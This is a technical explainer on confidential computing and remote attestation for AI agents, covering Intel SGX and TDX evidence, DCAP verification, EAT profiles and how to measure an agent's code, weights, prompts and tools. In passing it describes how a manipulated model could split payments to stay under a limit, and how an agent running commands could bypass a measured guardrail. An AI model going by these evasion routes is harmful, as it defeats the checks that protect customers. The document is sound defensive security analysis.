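# Attesting AI agents in trusted execution environments: vendor-specific and general profiles

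## Trusted hardware, remote attestation and AI agents

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. It is designed to stop the host's operating system and the people who run the host from reading or altering the code and data inside. Remote attestation lets a distant party check signed evidence of what a machine is running. Chip makers and cloud providers market the two together as confidential computing. Both have recently been applied to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, call outside tools and act for someone over many steps with little supervision.

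Suppose a bookkeeping firm offers such an agent, running on a server rented from a cloud provider, and the agent asks a customer for bank account credentials. The customer would like to know what software will hold the credentials and who can read that software's memory. On an ordinary server, the people who can read it include the firm's administrators, the cloud provider's administrators, and anyone who has broken into the operating system or the hypervisor (the layer of software that runs virtual machines). Encrypting the credentials on disk and on the network does not keep these people from reading them, because the agent has to decrypt the credentials to use them. The customer also has to rely on the firm's word about what software is running.

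Running the agent in a TEE protects its memory, at least in principle, but the customer still needs proof that the host is using one. Mike Bursell, director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, described this gap in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (2025). The customer wants a TEE because they don't trust the host, so the host's assurance that it is using one is worth very little. The hardware therefore has to provide proof that the customer can check remotely.

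### Four cryptographic terms

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. When a TEE records the hash of some code or configuration, engineers call that hash a measurement.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message.

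A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. In a certificate chain, each certificate contains the public key used to check the signature on the next, starting from a root key the checker already trusts. For TEEs, the root key usually belongs to the chip maker.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the checker sends and that the signed reply must contain. If an attacker replays an old reply, it will contain the wrong number.

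### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. These parties include other applications on the host, the operating system, the hypervisor, administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. Protection against people with physical access is limited, however. The same document puts long or invasive attacks on the chip out of scope, and *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the technology's protections, and ANSSI considers it a useful extra layer of defence but too weak against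 a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

The isolation works mainly through memory encryption. The processor keeps the protected program's data encrypted in ordinary memory chips, under a key that the host's software cannot obtain. It decrypts the data when they enter the processor, lets the program work on them in isolation, and encrypts them again before they return to memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for this protection to hold. A TEE is designed to exclude the host's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB, but how much software remains in it depends on the product.

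Intel's SGX protects a single program, or part of one, inside what Intel calls an enclave. The developer puts sensitive computation in the enclave and leaves an untrusted part outside to handle all contact with the operating system. This leaves little code to review, but splitting an application is laborious, so developers have turned to frameworks that put whole applications into the enclave along with a compatibility layer. ANSSI observes that this cancels the benefit of a small TCB. SGX is also poorly suited to programs that need a lot of memory and lacks support for graphics processors, which is a serious handicap for language models.

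A confidential virtual machine contains its own operating system, libraries and applications. AMD introduced the approach with SEV, whose current form is SEV-SNP; Intel's version is TDX and Arm's is CCA. Existing software runs in one without changes, so it is a natural choice for an agent assembled from many packages. The drawback is a larger TCB, some of which the user may not control. ANSSI found that in cloud offerings the provider typically supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and often does not release it for review. In the bookkeeping case, the cloud provider would then have some of its own code running beside the customer's credentials, even though it is shut out as an operator.

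AWS Nitro Enclaves use the word "enclave" in a different sense. Amazon's hypervisor creates a separate virtual machine from part of a rented server, with its own processor cores and memory, no disk, and no network connection except a local channel to the parent server. The bookkeeping firm's own administrators cannot look inside, but Amazon builds the isolation, runs the data centre and signs the evidence. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide from the research organisation RAND, lists Nitro Enclaves beside Intel's and AMD's products. They serve the same general purpose, but Nitro Enclaves offer much less protection to a customer who is worried about the cloud operator.

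Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A TEE in the main processor does not protect data once it reaches that memory. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU's memory and execution when it runs in confidential-computing mode. A customer then has two devices to check, often from different makers.

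A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is often discussed alongside TEEs, but it is not a TEE of this kind. It is a small component that protects keys and records how a machine booted. At each stage of start-up, the running software hashes the next piece of software and sends the hash to the TPM, which combines it with a register's current value, so the final value depends on the whole sequence. The TPM can sign these register values on request. It does not run the customer's program or shield that program's memory, so an administrator could read the bank credentials even on a machine with a faultless boot record. The Confidential Computing Consortium also notes that a TPM cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives are correct.

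### The path from evidence to decision

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main protocols, has a common vocabulary for remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets it out and was published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. This informational document names the roles and messages but leaves formats and protocols to other specifications. The bookkeeping case can illustrate the architecture, assuming the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine.

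Before an agent can be attested, the chip maker must place a signing key in the processor and issue a certificate for it. The certificate is an endorsement, which is a statement vouching for the platform's keys or capabilities. The builder of the agent's software must also publish a reference value, which is the measurement that a correct copy of the software produces.

1. The customer's side sends a nonce.
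2. The software in the virtual machine places the nonce in the report data, a field of the evidence that it may fill as it likes, typically with a hash that also covers a public key of its own.
3. The processor's trusted hardware and firmware sign the report data together with the measurement and details such as the firmware version. The signed statement is the evidence, and the machine that produced it is the attester.
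4. A verifier follows the certificate chain to the chip maker's root, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference value. It may apply further rules, for instance a minimum firmware version. It then signs its verdict, the attestation result.
5. The relying party, here the customer's credential store, applies its own policy to the verdict and releases the credentials or withholds them.

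ANSSI recommends that secrets reach the program only after successful attestation. The program's image is not encrypted before the program starts, so anyone handling the image could read a secret stored in it.

One organisation may fill several roles. The customer, for example, could run its own verifier or use somebody else's. Evidence can take either of two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and receives a result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without having to interpret it. Either way, the relying party bases its decision on the result. Birkholz and colleagues note that evidence is often specific to a device and vendor, whereas results can be vendor-neutral if the verifier can translate the evidence.

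A favourable verdict proves less than it may seem to. According to ANSSI, the hardware hashes the image that the host loads at launch, and memory pages added later are not covered unless the launched code itself checks whatever it loads next. This account is more exact than Bursell's talk, which describes the measurement as a hash of every bit in the running memory. The nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the measured values may be much older. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that when an agent's code is proprietary, attestation can tie the agent to a particular program but cannot convince a customer who has never seen the program that it is safe. An auditor who has inspected the code can help by publishing findings together with the code's hash.

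### What an agent consists of

For a simple web service, a measurement of the code would mostly establish what software is running. An agent has more parts. Its runtime code is the loop that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The agent also includes the model's trained weights and the instructions that set its task and limits, usually called a system prompt. It has tools it may call, a memory of earlier conversations and stored documents, and credentials for the services it uses.

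These parts can change independently. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identity of a model from that of a configured agent because two deployments of the same weights can behave differently when their prompts, tool permissions and credentials differ. Somebody at the bookkeeping firm could delete an instruction to get approval before making any payment without changing the model or runtime code. Many of the parts are also on other machines. Forough and colleagues sketch a trust boundary for a single agent that puts the model, local memory, credentials and checks on tool use inside the TEE, but leaves external storage, interfaces and tools outside it or only partly covered. Once the agent passes credentials to an external tool, the TEE no longer protects them.

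Ordinary identity credentials do not show which parts are present in an agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid, correctly issued credential while running a compromised model.

The firm might offer its logs instead. Many agent systems keep a signed record of each action, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains that the signature proves the record came from a key the runtime holds, but not what software the runtime was running. A firm that had secretly swapped the model or disabled a safety filter could still give the customer a well-formed log with valid signatures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adds that a log cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, and therefore asks for a second record that the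 agent does not write, such as a mail gateway's list of the messages it delivered.

Some designs use the word attestation for checks that have the same weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an "attestation plane" that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt hash with approved versions before the agent runs. It describes these as "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". Such a check may well catch a tool replaced by mistake, but it gives a remote customer nothing to verify, and anyone who controls the process can determine the result.

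Hardware evidence improves on this because the firm cannot access the key that signs it. The customer still has to trust the chip maker's endorsements and an independent verifier, as Sokolov concedes. The evidence can identify the program that wrote a log, but it does not ensure that the log is complete. Somebody would still have to read the program to learn which events it records.

### Tokens, profiles and the choice at issue

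*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines the IETF's general format for attestation evidence and results. It is a Proposed Standard. An EAT is a signed set of claims, each a name with a value, written in either JSON or CBOR, a compact binary encoding. The simplest example in the document has five claims: a nonce, a device serial number, a number identifying the manufacturer, and the software's name and version. A sample for a TEE has a nonce, a manifest describing the software, and claims that the manufacturer authorised the software that booted and that debugging has been off since boot.

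The format is deliberately loose. The base standard makes no individual claim mandatory, permits many signature algorithms, and by default has receivers ignore claims they do not recognise. As a result, two products could both follow the standard and still not be interoperable.

A profile is a document that remedies this by specifying, for one purpose, which claims a token must or must not contain, how to encode and sign them, how the verifier finds the right key and how it checks freshness. It may also define new claims. A receiver that follows a full profile can decode, verify and check the freshness of every token from a sender that follows it too. The EAT document includes a profile for small devices, which requires CBOR, a new nonce for each request and one of three signature algorithms. Adding even one required claim creates a different profile, which must have a different identifier.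 The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, has also published the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, which puts a device's measurements inside a signed CBOR token. The IETF doesn't require profiles to be registered or published on the standards track, so the existence of a profile doesn't show that anybody has adopted it.

A profile for attested agents can be vendor-specific or general. A vendor-specific profile takes its fields and checks from one maker's chips, so it can specify exactly which bits of an Intel TDX report to test and which certificates to follow. A general profile defines claims that should mean the same on any TEE, for example that debugging is off. Lundblade and colleagues lean towards general claims. They advise against a claim that merely copies a chip's status register, because another maker's chip is unlikely to have the same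 register with the same bits. But they call the goal of making claims general lofty and difficult, and they allow proprietary claims, which they expect will often be the easiest way to proceed.

The difference matters to the bookkeeping customer when the firm moves its agent from Intel servers to AMD ones. With a vendor-specific profile, the customer needs a second profile and a verifier that understands AMD's evidence. With a general profile, the credential store can keep its policy, but someone has to decide whether Intel's and AMD's evidence justifies the same claim, and the translation software becomes part of the TCB. The RATS architecture also permits keeping the evidence vendor-specific and making only the attestation result general. The credential store then doesn't have to handle hardware details, but the customer depends on whoever wrote the verifier and on how much of the original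 evidence they chose to include in the result.

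## How Intel SGX turns a program's code into signed evidence

Any profile for attested agents, vendor-specific or general, must start from evidence that a particular chip produced. Intel's SGX is a good first example because Intel documents each field of the evidence, and because TDX, Intel's newer technology for whole virtual machines, still uses SGX to sign TDX evidence. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent includes a small program that holds a customer's bank credentials and refuses any payment above $500, and the firm puts just that program in an SGX enclave. The customer wants to check that only this program will receive the credentials.

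### Building and measuring the enclave

An enclave starts out as an ordinary file on the host's disk. The host's operating system loads it with a set of special instructions, and the processor keeps a running hash of each loading step. ECREATE reserves a range of addresses and starts the hash. EADD adds a page, which is a block of 4,096 bytes, and the page's position and permissions go into the hash. EEXTEND hashes the page's contents 256 bytes at a time, so a whole page takes sixteen of these steps. EINIT finishes the build. The result is a 256-bit value, MRENCLAVE, which is the enclave's measurement:

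MRENCLAVE = SHA-256(ECREATE record ‖ EADD record ‖ EEXTEND record 1 ‖ … ‖ EEXTEND record 16 ‖ next page …)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the records end to end. Each record includes positions as well as contents, so an operating system that loads the right pages in the wrong places produces a different MRENCLAVE.

Like other launch measurements, MRENCLAVE does not cover memory added after launch. On newer processors, a running enclave can request more memory. According to Intel's processor manual, the operating system then supplies a page of zeros, which the enclave must accept before using it. The manual also describes a CONFIGID field, which can hold the hash of a key for verifying content the program loads after launch.

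The file also contains a signature structure from the developer, which includes the expected MRENCLAVE, a product ID (ISVPRODID), a security version number (ISVSVN) and the developer's public key. At EINIT, the processor checks the signature and compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the one it has computed. If they differ, it does not start the enclave. If they match, it records a hash of the developer's public key as MRSIGNER. It also copies the product ID and security version number from the signature structure, as the instruction reference *EINIT* describes.

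These launch checks do not establish who the developer is. According to Intel's developer guide, the processor does not check any certificate chain for the developer's key, so anyone can modify an enclave and re-sign it with their own key. MRSIGNER identifies only the key, so the customer needs another way to learn that the key belongs to the bookkeeping firm.

The processor also records the enclave's attributes, including a debug flag. When the flag is on, a debugger on the host can read and change the enclave's memory. The flag is not an input to MRENCLAVE, so the same program can have the same MRENCLAVE whether the flag is on or off. A customer who checks only the measurement could send the bank credentials to a debug enclave.

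### A toy enclave with one byte changed

If the payment program fits on a single page and stores its limit as the text "500", starting at byte 1,000, changing the "5" to a "9" raises the limit to $900. Byte 1,000 lies in the fourth block of 256 bytes, so the running hash matches the original through the third block and differs from the fourth block onward. The remaining twelve blocks are unchanged, but the processor combines them with a different running value, so the final MRENCLAVE has no visible resemblance to the original. Likewise, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

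What happens next depends on who signs the altered program.

| Program | Does it start? | MRENCLAVE | MRSIGNER | Customer who requires the original MRENCLAVE | Customer who requires the firm's MRSIGNER and product ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 limit, signed by the firm | Yes | Original | Firm's key | Accepts | Accepts |
| $900 limit, old signature structure | No | – | – | – | – |
| $900 limit, signed by an intruder | Yes | New | Intruder's key | Rejects | Rejects |
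| $900 limit, signed by the firm | Yes | New | Firm's key | Rejects | Accepts, if the security version is high enough |

In its quote library manual, Intel (2025) offers verifiers both policies. Requiring an exact MRENCLAVE means updating the verifier whenever the firm changes the enclave, which could be tedious for an agent with frequent releases. The verifier can avoid this work by requiring MRSIGNER and a product ID instead, but the customer then trusts every program the firm signs for that product at an accepted version, including programs nobody outside the firm has seen.

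Requiring a minimum security version excludes old releases with known flaws, but it does little to restrain the signer, who chooses the version number. Intel advises raising the number only for security fixes, so very different programs can legitimately share one. Anyone who steals the firm's signing key can also sign programs with any version number, and Intel recommends keeping the key in another enclave or a hardware security module. A customer who accepts any program from the firm can at least store the MRENCLAVE from each quote and find out later which build received the credentials.

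A customer who insists on the original MRENCLAVE must still partly trust the signer, because of how enclaves store data. The processor can give an enclave a "seal key" for encrypting data on disk. Intel's processor manual describes two kinds. A key based on MRENCLAVE is available only to the identical program. A key based on MRSIGNER is also available to the signer's other releases of the same product, provided their security version is equal or higher. If the approved payment program seals the credentials with an MRSIGNER-based key, the firm's next release on that machine can decrypt them, even if the customer would not have approved that release. The evidence does not show which key the program uses, so somebody has to read the code to find out.

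### From a local report to a signed quote

Once the enclave is running, it can use the EREPORT instruction to ask the processor for a report on itself. The report is 384 bytes long, more than half of them reserved. Intel lists these main fields:

| Field | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CPUSVN | 16 | Security version of the processor, including its microcode |
| Attributes | 16 | Flags, including debug |
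| MRENCLAVE | 32 | Hash of the enclave as built |
| MRSIGNER | 32 | Hash of the signer's public key |
| ISVPRODID | 2 | Product ID chosen by the signer |
| ISVSVN | 2 | Security version chosen by the signer |
| Report data | 64 | Anything the enclave chooses |

The 64 bytes of report data can hold a hash of the customer's nonce and the enclave's new public key, and the enclave sends the key alongside. The customer can then encrypt the credentials so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them. Report data also help to tell copies of a program apart. Intel's developer guide notes that the fields the processor fills automatically cannot distinguish two running instances, and advises adding a random number.

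A customer elsewhere cannot check this report. The processor authenticates it with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that takes a secret key to compute or verify. Only the enclave to which the report is addressed, on the same processor, can obtain that key. Intel therefore supplies another enclave, the Quoting Enclave, to convert the report into something that works at a distance:

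1. The payment enclave asks for a report addressed to the Quoting Enclave. Ordinary software on the host carries the report across.
2. The Quoting Enclave obtains its report key from the processor and checks the MAC. A correct MAC shows that the report came from an enclave on the same machine and that nobody altered it on the way.
3. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with its attestation key, using ECDSA, a common public-key signature algorithm. The signed structure is the quote.

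The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key itself, so a verifier needs a reason to trust it. Here SGX uses report data a second time. The Quoting Enclave produces a report about itself with a hash of the attestation key in the report data. A further Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, signs that report with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which the processor derives from secrets in its fuses. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. The complete chain is:

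Intel's root certificate → Intel's intermediate certificate → PCK certificate → Quoting Enclave's report and attestation key → payment enclave's report

The PCK depends on the machine and on the security versions of its processor firmware and certification enclave. After a security update, the machine derives a new PCK, and Intel's certificate for that key lists the new version numbers. This should prevent an unpatched machine from signing as a patched one, unless an attacker extracts the keys.

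Servers with several processors need an extra registration step, because the processors must act as one platform with shared root keys. According to Intel's documentation for its registration and certification services, Intel keeps a copy of these keys in its database if the operator registers the server directly. With indirect registration, Intel discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK. The certificate's CachedKeys flag shows whether Intel stores the keys, so a customer who objects can refuse the machine.

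### Checking the quote

The quote contains the two reports, the signatures and, usually, the PCK certificate chain. The verifier also needs Intel's current revocation lists, a description of the genuine Quoting Enclave, and a table of acceptable firmware versions. The checks run roughly as follows:

1. Follow the PCK certificate to Intel's root and confirm that Intel has not revoked any certificate in the chain.
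2. Check the PCK's signature on the Quoting Enclave's report, the hash of the attestation key inside it, and the attestation key's signature on the payment enclave's report.
3. Compare the Quoting Enclave's MRSIGNER, product ID and attributes with the values Intel publishes, and look up the status of its security version.
4. Look up the status of the platform's TCB.
5. Check that the payment enclave's debug flag is off, that its MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER is acceptable, that its security version is high enough, and that the report data match the expected nonce and key.

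Intel's library carries out the first four steps and leaves the fifth to its caller. Intel states that the library's verification function confirms that a genuine enclave produced the report but does not identify whose enclave it is. An intruder's own enclave, running on a fully patched server, would therefore pass the first four steps.

Intel uses the looser, signer-based policy for its own software and does not publish an MRENCLAVE for the Quoting Enclave in step 3. Even a customer who accepts only one exact build of the payment program therefore trusts Intel to sign sound quoting enclaves.

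For step 4, the verifier compares the version numbers in the PCK certificate with a list of TCB levels, starting from the highest. The certificate contains sixteen component numbers and one for the certification enclave, PCESVN. The platform belongs to the first level at which every one of its numbers is equal to or greater than the required value. A sample list from Intel has two levels with the same component requirements. The higher level requires a PCESVN of 11 and has the status UpToDate, while the lower one requires 5 and has the status OutOfDate. A server that meets all the component requirements and has a PCESVN of 10 is therefore out of date. If even one component falls short, the server matches neither level and is unsupported.

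Intel defines seven status values:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the updates that Intel currently enforces |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Up to date, but the enclave's own code may need extra defences against a known problem |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Up to date, but the platform's settings may need changing |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Up to date, but both of these changes may be needed |
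| OutOfDate | The platform lacks an enforced update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks an enforced update and its settings may need changing |
| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy |

The intermediate values require judgement. With SWHardeningNeeded, for example, the quote cannot show whether the developer added the defences, so the customer has to know the code that the MRENCLAVE identifies. Intel leaves the final decision to the relying party, who may reasonably accept an out-of-date platform if the missing fixes are only for minor flaws.

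A server can also be marked "UpToDate" when it lacks the fix for a publicly disclosed flaw. Intel offers two editions of the TCB data. It commonly updates the "early" edition on the day a flaw is disclosed and the "standard" edition, which is the default, twelve months later. If Intel discloses a flaw in March, a verifier with early data will typically mark an unpatched server OutOfDate that month, while one with standard data may mark it UpToDate until the following March. The delay gives data centres time to install updates, but two correctly written verifiers can return different results for the same quote. For a program that holds bank credentials, early data seem the safer choice. Ideally, an attestation result would record which edition the verifier used, which is easy to do because Intel numbers its data sets.

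When Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer assesses it for vulnerabilities, and it warns that the platform will not get any positive attestation result. This assumes that the verifier uses early data or the newest data set. Before servicing ends, Intel says, there may be a period when updates no longer go to the broad market but the company may sell extended servicing.

### From Intel's EPID service to DCAP

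Intel's first attestation service required verifiers to rely on Intel much more directly, because the relying party sent each quote to the service to have its signature checked. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, the company built the service around Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme, to protect users' privacy. Each machine has its own private key, but verifiers check signatures from the whole group with one public key and cannot tell which member signed. With ordinary key pairs, websites could pool their records and follow one computer from site to site.

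This arrangement was less attractive in data centres. Large enterprises and service providers told Intel they wanted their own attestation services. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* gives several reasons: some networks cannot reach the internet, some organisations want to keep the decisions in-house, and some distributed applications should not rely on a single point of verification. Anonymity could also be a disadvantage, since some operators are not allowed to have anonymous platforms.

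Intel replaced EPID with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which uses the ECDSA quotes and PCK certificates described above. DCAP gives up EPID's anonymity because each quote includes an identifier that stays the same for a given Quoting Enclave on a given platform, so anyone who sees two quotes can tell whether they came from the same server. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors already supported only ECDSA attestation, according to Intel's support pages. Intel shut down the EPID service on April 2, 2025, explaining that many older products were past their servicing lifetime and that newer ones used only DCAP.

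Older descriptions of SGX are therefore partly out of date. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps for a quote from the challenge to the EPID signature and mentions DCAP as an alternative. Most of those steps still apply, but DCAP is now the only option. Intel's developer guide, last revised in October 2023, still lists EPID as supported.

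Anyone can now run a verifier, including the customer, its bank, an auditor or the cloud provider. Intel releases the software as open source, and a data centre can keep a local cache of Intel's certificates and TCB data, as Intel's design document for the cache describes. A stale cache could hide a recent revocation, so the verifier should check the dates on the cached data. The sample TCB files in Intel's documentation have a next-update date thirty days after the issue date. A customer who doesn't want to run a verifier can use Intel's hosted one, Trust Authority, which Intel limits to ECDSA quotes.

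The verifier can run on a machine without SGX. If the machine has SGX, the verifier can check the evidence inside another Intel enclave and get a report proving that this enclave produced the result. Intel cautions that without SGX, nobody can verify the result cryptographically. This probably matters little to a customer who runs the verifier on its own trusted computer, but more if the bookkeeping firm hosts the verifier.

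DCAP removes Intel from individual attestation decisions, but Intel still controls the endorsements. It issues the PCK certificates, decides which ones to revoke and determines what counts as up to date. It can also change the service that verifiers depend on. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, gave April 30, 2026 as the extended end date for two old versions of the certification interface, so operators of older verifiers had to migrate.

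SGX remains available on servers, and Intel's attestation page refers to both the Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 families. In release notes from December 2025, Intel said it expected to end updates for the Windows versions of its SGX development kit, platform software and DCAP by the end of 2026. Those plans did not affect the Linux versions.

### Why TDX quotes also depend on SGX

With TDX, the firm could run its whole agent in a virtual machine without writing an enclave, but the virtual machine's evidence would still pass through one. As with SGX, the processor authenticates a TDX report with a MAC that can be verified only on the same machine. An SGX enclave on that machine, which Intel lists as TD_QE, therefore turns the report into a signed quote. The SGX Provisioning Certification Key certifies this enclave.

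A TDX verifier therefore repeats much of the SGX procedure. It checks the identity of an SGX enclave, reads the sixteen component versions from an SGX certificate and compares the PCESVN. It then compares a further set of version numbers from the virtual machine's own report. These cover the TDX module, the Intel software that manages the protected virtual machines. Newer versions of the module require one more lookup.

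A server that hosts only TDX virtual machines therefore also needs working SGX, and its SGX components belong to the TCB of every TDX quote. An attacker who stole the attestation key from the quoting enclave could sign false TDX evidence without breaking into any virtual machine. A TDX profile must also handle fields and certificates with SGX in their names, even if no customer runs an enclave.

### What the enclave model costs an agent

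An agent is especially awkward to split between an enclave and an untrusted part, because nearly every tool call uses a file or the network and so must pass through the untrusted part. Intel's developer guide warns that the host can observe these calls and falsify the results. In one of its examples, an attacker drops an enclave's request to save encrypted data and reports that the file was written. An agent that relied on this report could lose its record of a payment and make the payment again.

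The host also decides which of the enclave's functions to call and in what order. If the payment program had one function to check the limit and another to send the money, a hostile host could skip the check. To prevent this, the developer would have to put both steps in one function or have the enclave record which payments it had checked. MRENCLAVE would be correct even if the developer did neither.

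Memory is another limitation, though less so than it used to be. Enclave pages occupy a reserved area, the Enclave Page Cache, whose size the firmware typically sets at start-up. When this area is full, the operating system has to move pages out. According to Intel's processor manual, the system blocks the page, interrupts any threads running in the enclave, and has the processor encrypt the page before it goes to ordinary memory. A language model typically reads most of its weights for each word or word fragment it generates, so a model too large for the cache would trigger this procedure continually. On recent servers the cache may be big enough. The vendor enclaive lists a maximum cache size of 1 terabyte, and a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights.

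Graphics processors remain the harder problem because an enclave does not protect their memory. Running a large model entirely on the main processor would avoid this but usually be much slower.

For an agent, then, SGX best suits a small component such as the payment program, with the model running elsewhere. The quote would show the customer which program holds the credentials and enforces the $500 limit. It would provide no evidence about the model that proposes the payments, and a manipulated model could still get ten payments of $499 approved unless the program also limited the total.

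## Measuring an AI agent's code, model, instructions and tools

To give the customer evidence about the whole agent, the bookkeeping firm could run it in a confidential virtual machine and try to attest the model, the system prompt and the tool list along with the code. How much the customer learns depends on who computed each value in the evidence. There are three possibilities:

- A value is hardware-measured if the processor or its firmware computes the hash, as with SGX's MRENCLAVE.
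- A value is software-measured if a program inside the TEE computes the hash and that program has itself been through measurement. The customer or an auditor can read the program's source code to see that it hashes the right thing.
- A value is asserted if it comes from the firm with nothing behind it that the customer can check. If the agent copies its model's name from a settings file into the evidence, the processor's signature does not make the name true.

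In a demonstration, Sokolov combined an agent's log with boot registers from a software imitation of a TPM. These registers have the same format as a real chip's, but anyone who controls the machine could change them. Sokolov plans a hardware study next.

### From the launch measurement to the agent's files

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a research system, Omega, that measures most parts of an agent. It runs many agents inside one AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 for the models. The measurements form a chain:

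1. Before the virtual machine starts, AMD's hardware measures a small program, the trusted monitor.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the kernel (the core of the operating system). The system records a hash of each and compares it with a reference value stored in the monitor. If either differs, the boot stops.
3. When a user first calls an application, Omega fetches its code, model and policy from a registry, along with any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. An attestation service hashes each item and keeps the results in protected memory.
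4. After each task, the service combines these stored hashes with new ones for the user's input, the user's policy and the result.

The hardware measures only the monitor, and software measures everything after it. The monitor runs at AMD's highest privilege level inside the virtual machine, so neither the kernel nor the agents can alter the boot record. The hashes of the model and the agent's code are less protected because the attestation service runs one level down. A serious bug in that service could produce a false hash for the model while AMD's signature remained valid.

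The firm could avoid this by putting everything in the launch image, but then each agent would need its own virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. Omega attests the shared platform once and then measures only what is new.

Omega's boot record uses a virtual TPM, which is a software TPM that the monitor protects. Like a hardware TPM, it has registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

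new value = H(old value ‖ H(item))

Suppose the firm's start-up code extends a register with the system prompt and then with the tool list. The verifier receives a log of both hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed register. An intruder who takes over the agent later cannot remove the original prompt from the record, because the register resets only when the virtual machine restarts, but can load a new prompt without recording it. Intel TDX includes four such runtime registers in its own evidence, while SEV-SNP has no equivalent and needs a virtual TPM. In both cases software determines what is recorded, so a prompt's hash in a TDX register is still software-measured.

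### Coverage of each part

The table shows what the firm can achieve for each part of the agent.

| Part | Does the launch measurement cover it? | How to add it | Who computes the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime code | Yes, if it is in the launch image | Build it into the image, or hash it during boot | Processor, or measured boot software |
| Model weights | Rarely, because the files are so large | Hash them on loading, or check their integrity during decryption | Measured loading software |
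| System prompt | Only if it is in the launch image | Keep it in a separate file and hash the file on loading | Measured runtime |
| Tool list and policy | Only if they are in the launch image | List them in a manifest and extend a register with its hash | Measured runtime |
| Memory | No, because it keeps changing | Encrypt it and number each version | Measured storage software, which can detect tampering but has no reference value |
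| Remote models and tools | No | Record the address and certificate, or get evidence from the provider | The provider, if anyone |

Runtime code is the easiest part of an agent to measure, except for some scripts. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, published by the American non-profit MITRE, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) use a Linux feature that hashes programs and libraries as they load. They note that the feature works best for compiled programs and may miss scripts that a program downloads or generates while running. Many agents are written in Python, and some write and run code of their own, so this gap could be large.

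Model weights are hard to measure because their files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and MITRE considers the delay from hashing them all at boot unacceptable. Its framework therefore has the firm store the weights under authenticated encryption, which adds a tag that reveals any alteration when the weights are decrypted. The machine has to decrypt them anyway, so the check adds little work. For the customer, this assurance seems weaker than hashing, though MITRE calls the two equivalent. The tag shows that somebody with the key encrypted these weights, and the firm may well have the key. To identify the model, the customer also needs either a digest of the weights in the evidence, which MITRE recommends, or the model publisher's signature on a manifest of the files.

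MITRE recommends storing system prompts in separate configuration files so that each file gets its own hash. If the prompt is part of the program, changing the prompt or changing a payment routine alters the same hash, so a verifier can't tell from the hash which one changed. Even a separate file holds only the fixed part of the instructions. In Omega's sample application, the code assembles each prompt from fixed text, the user's request and a list of available tools, so the complete prompt is different every time.

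A firm may also want to keep its prompt secret. For this reason, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent out of the measurement. The launch image contains an open-source wrapper with a guardrail, which is a filter that checks the agent's inputs, outputs and, where applicable, tool calls. The developer loads the private agent after launch. In all ten trials, changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a measurement that failed verification. However, the developer can change the prompt at any time without affecting the measurement, and an agent that ran commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only non-executable material, such as prompts, after launch, but this would exclude any agent that brings its own code.

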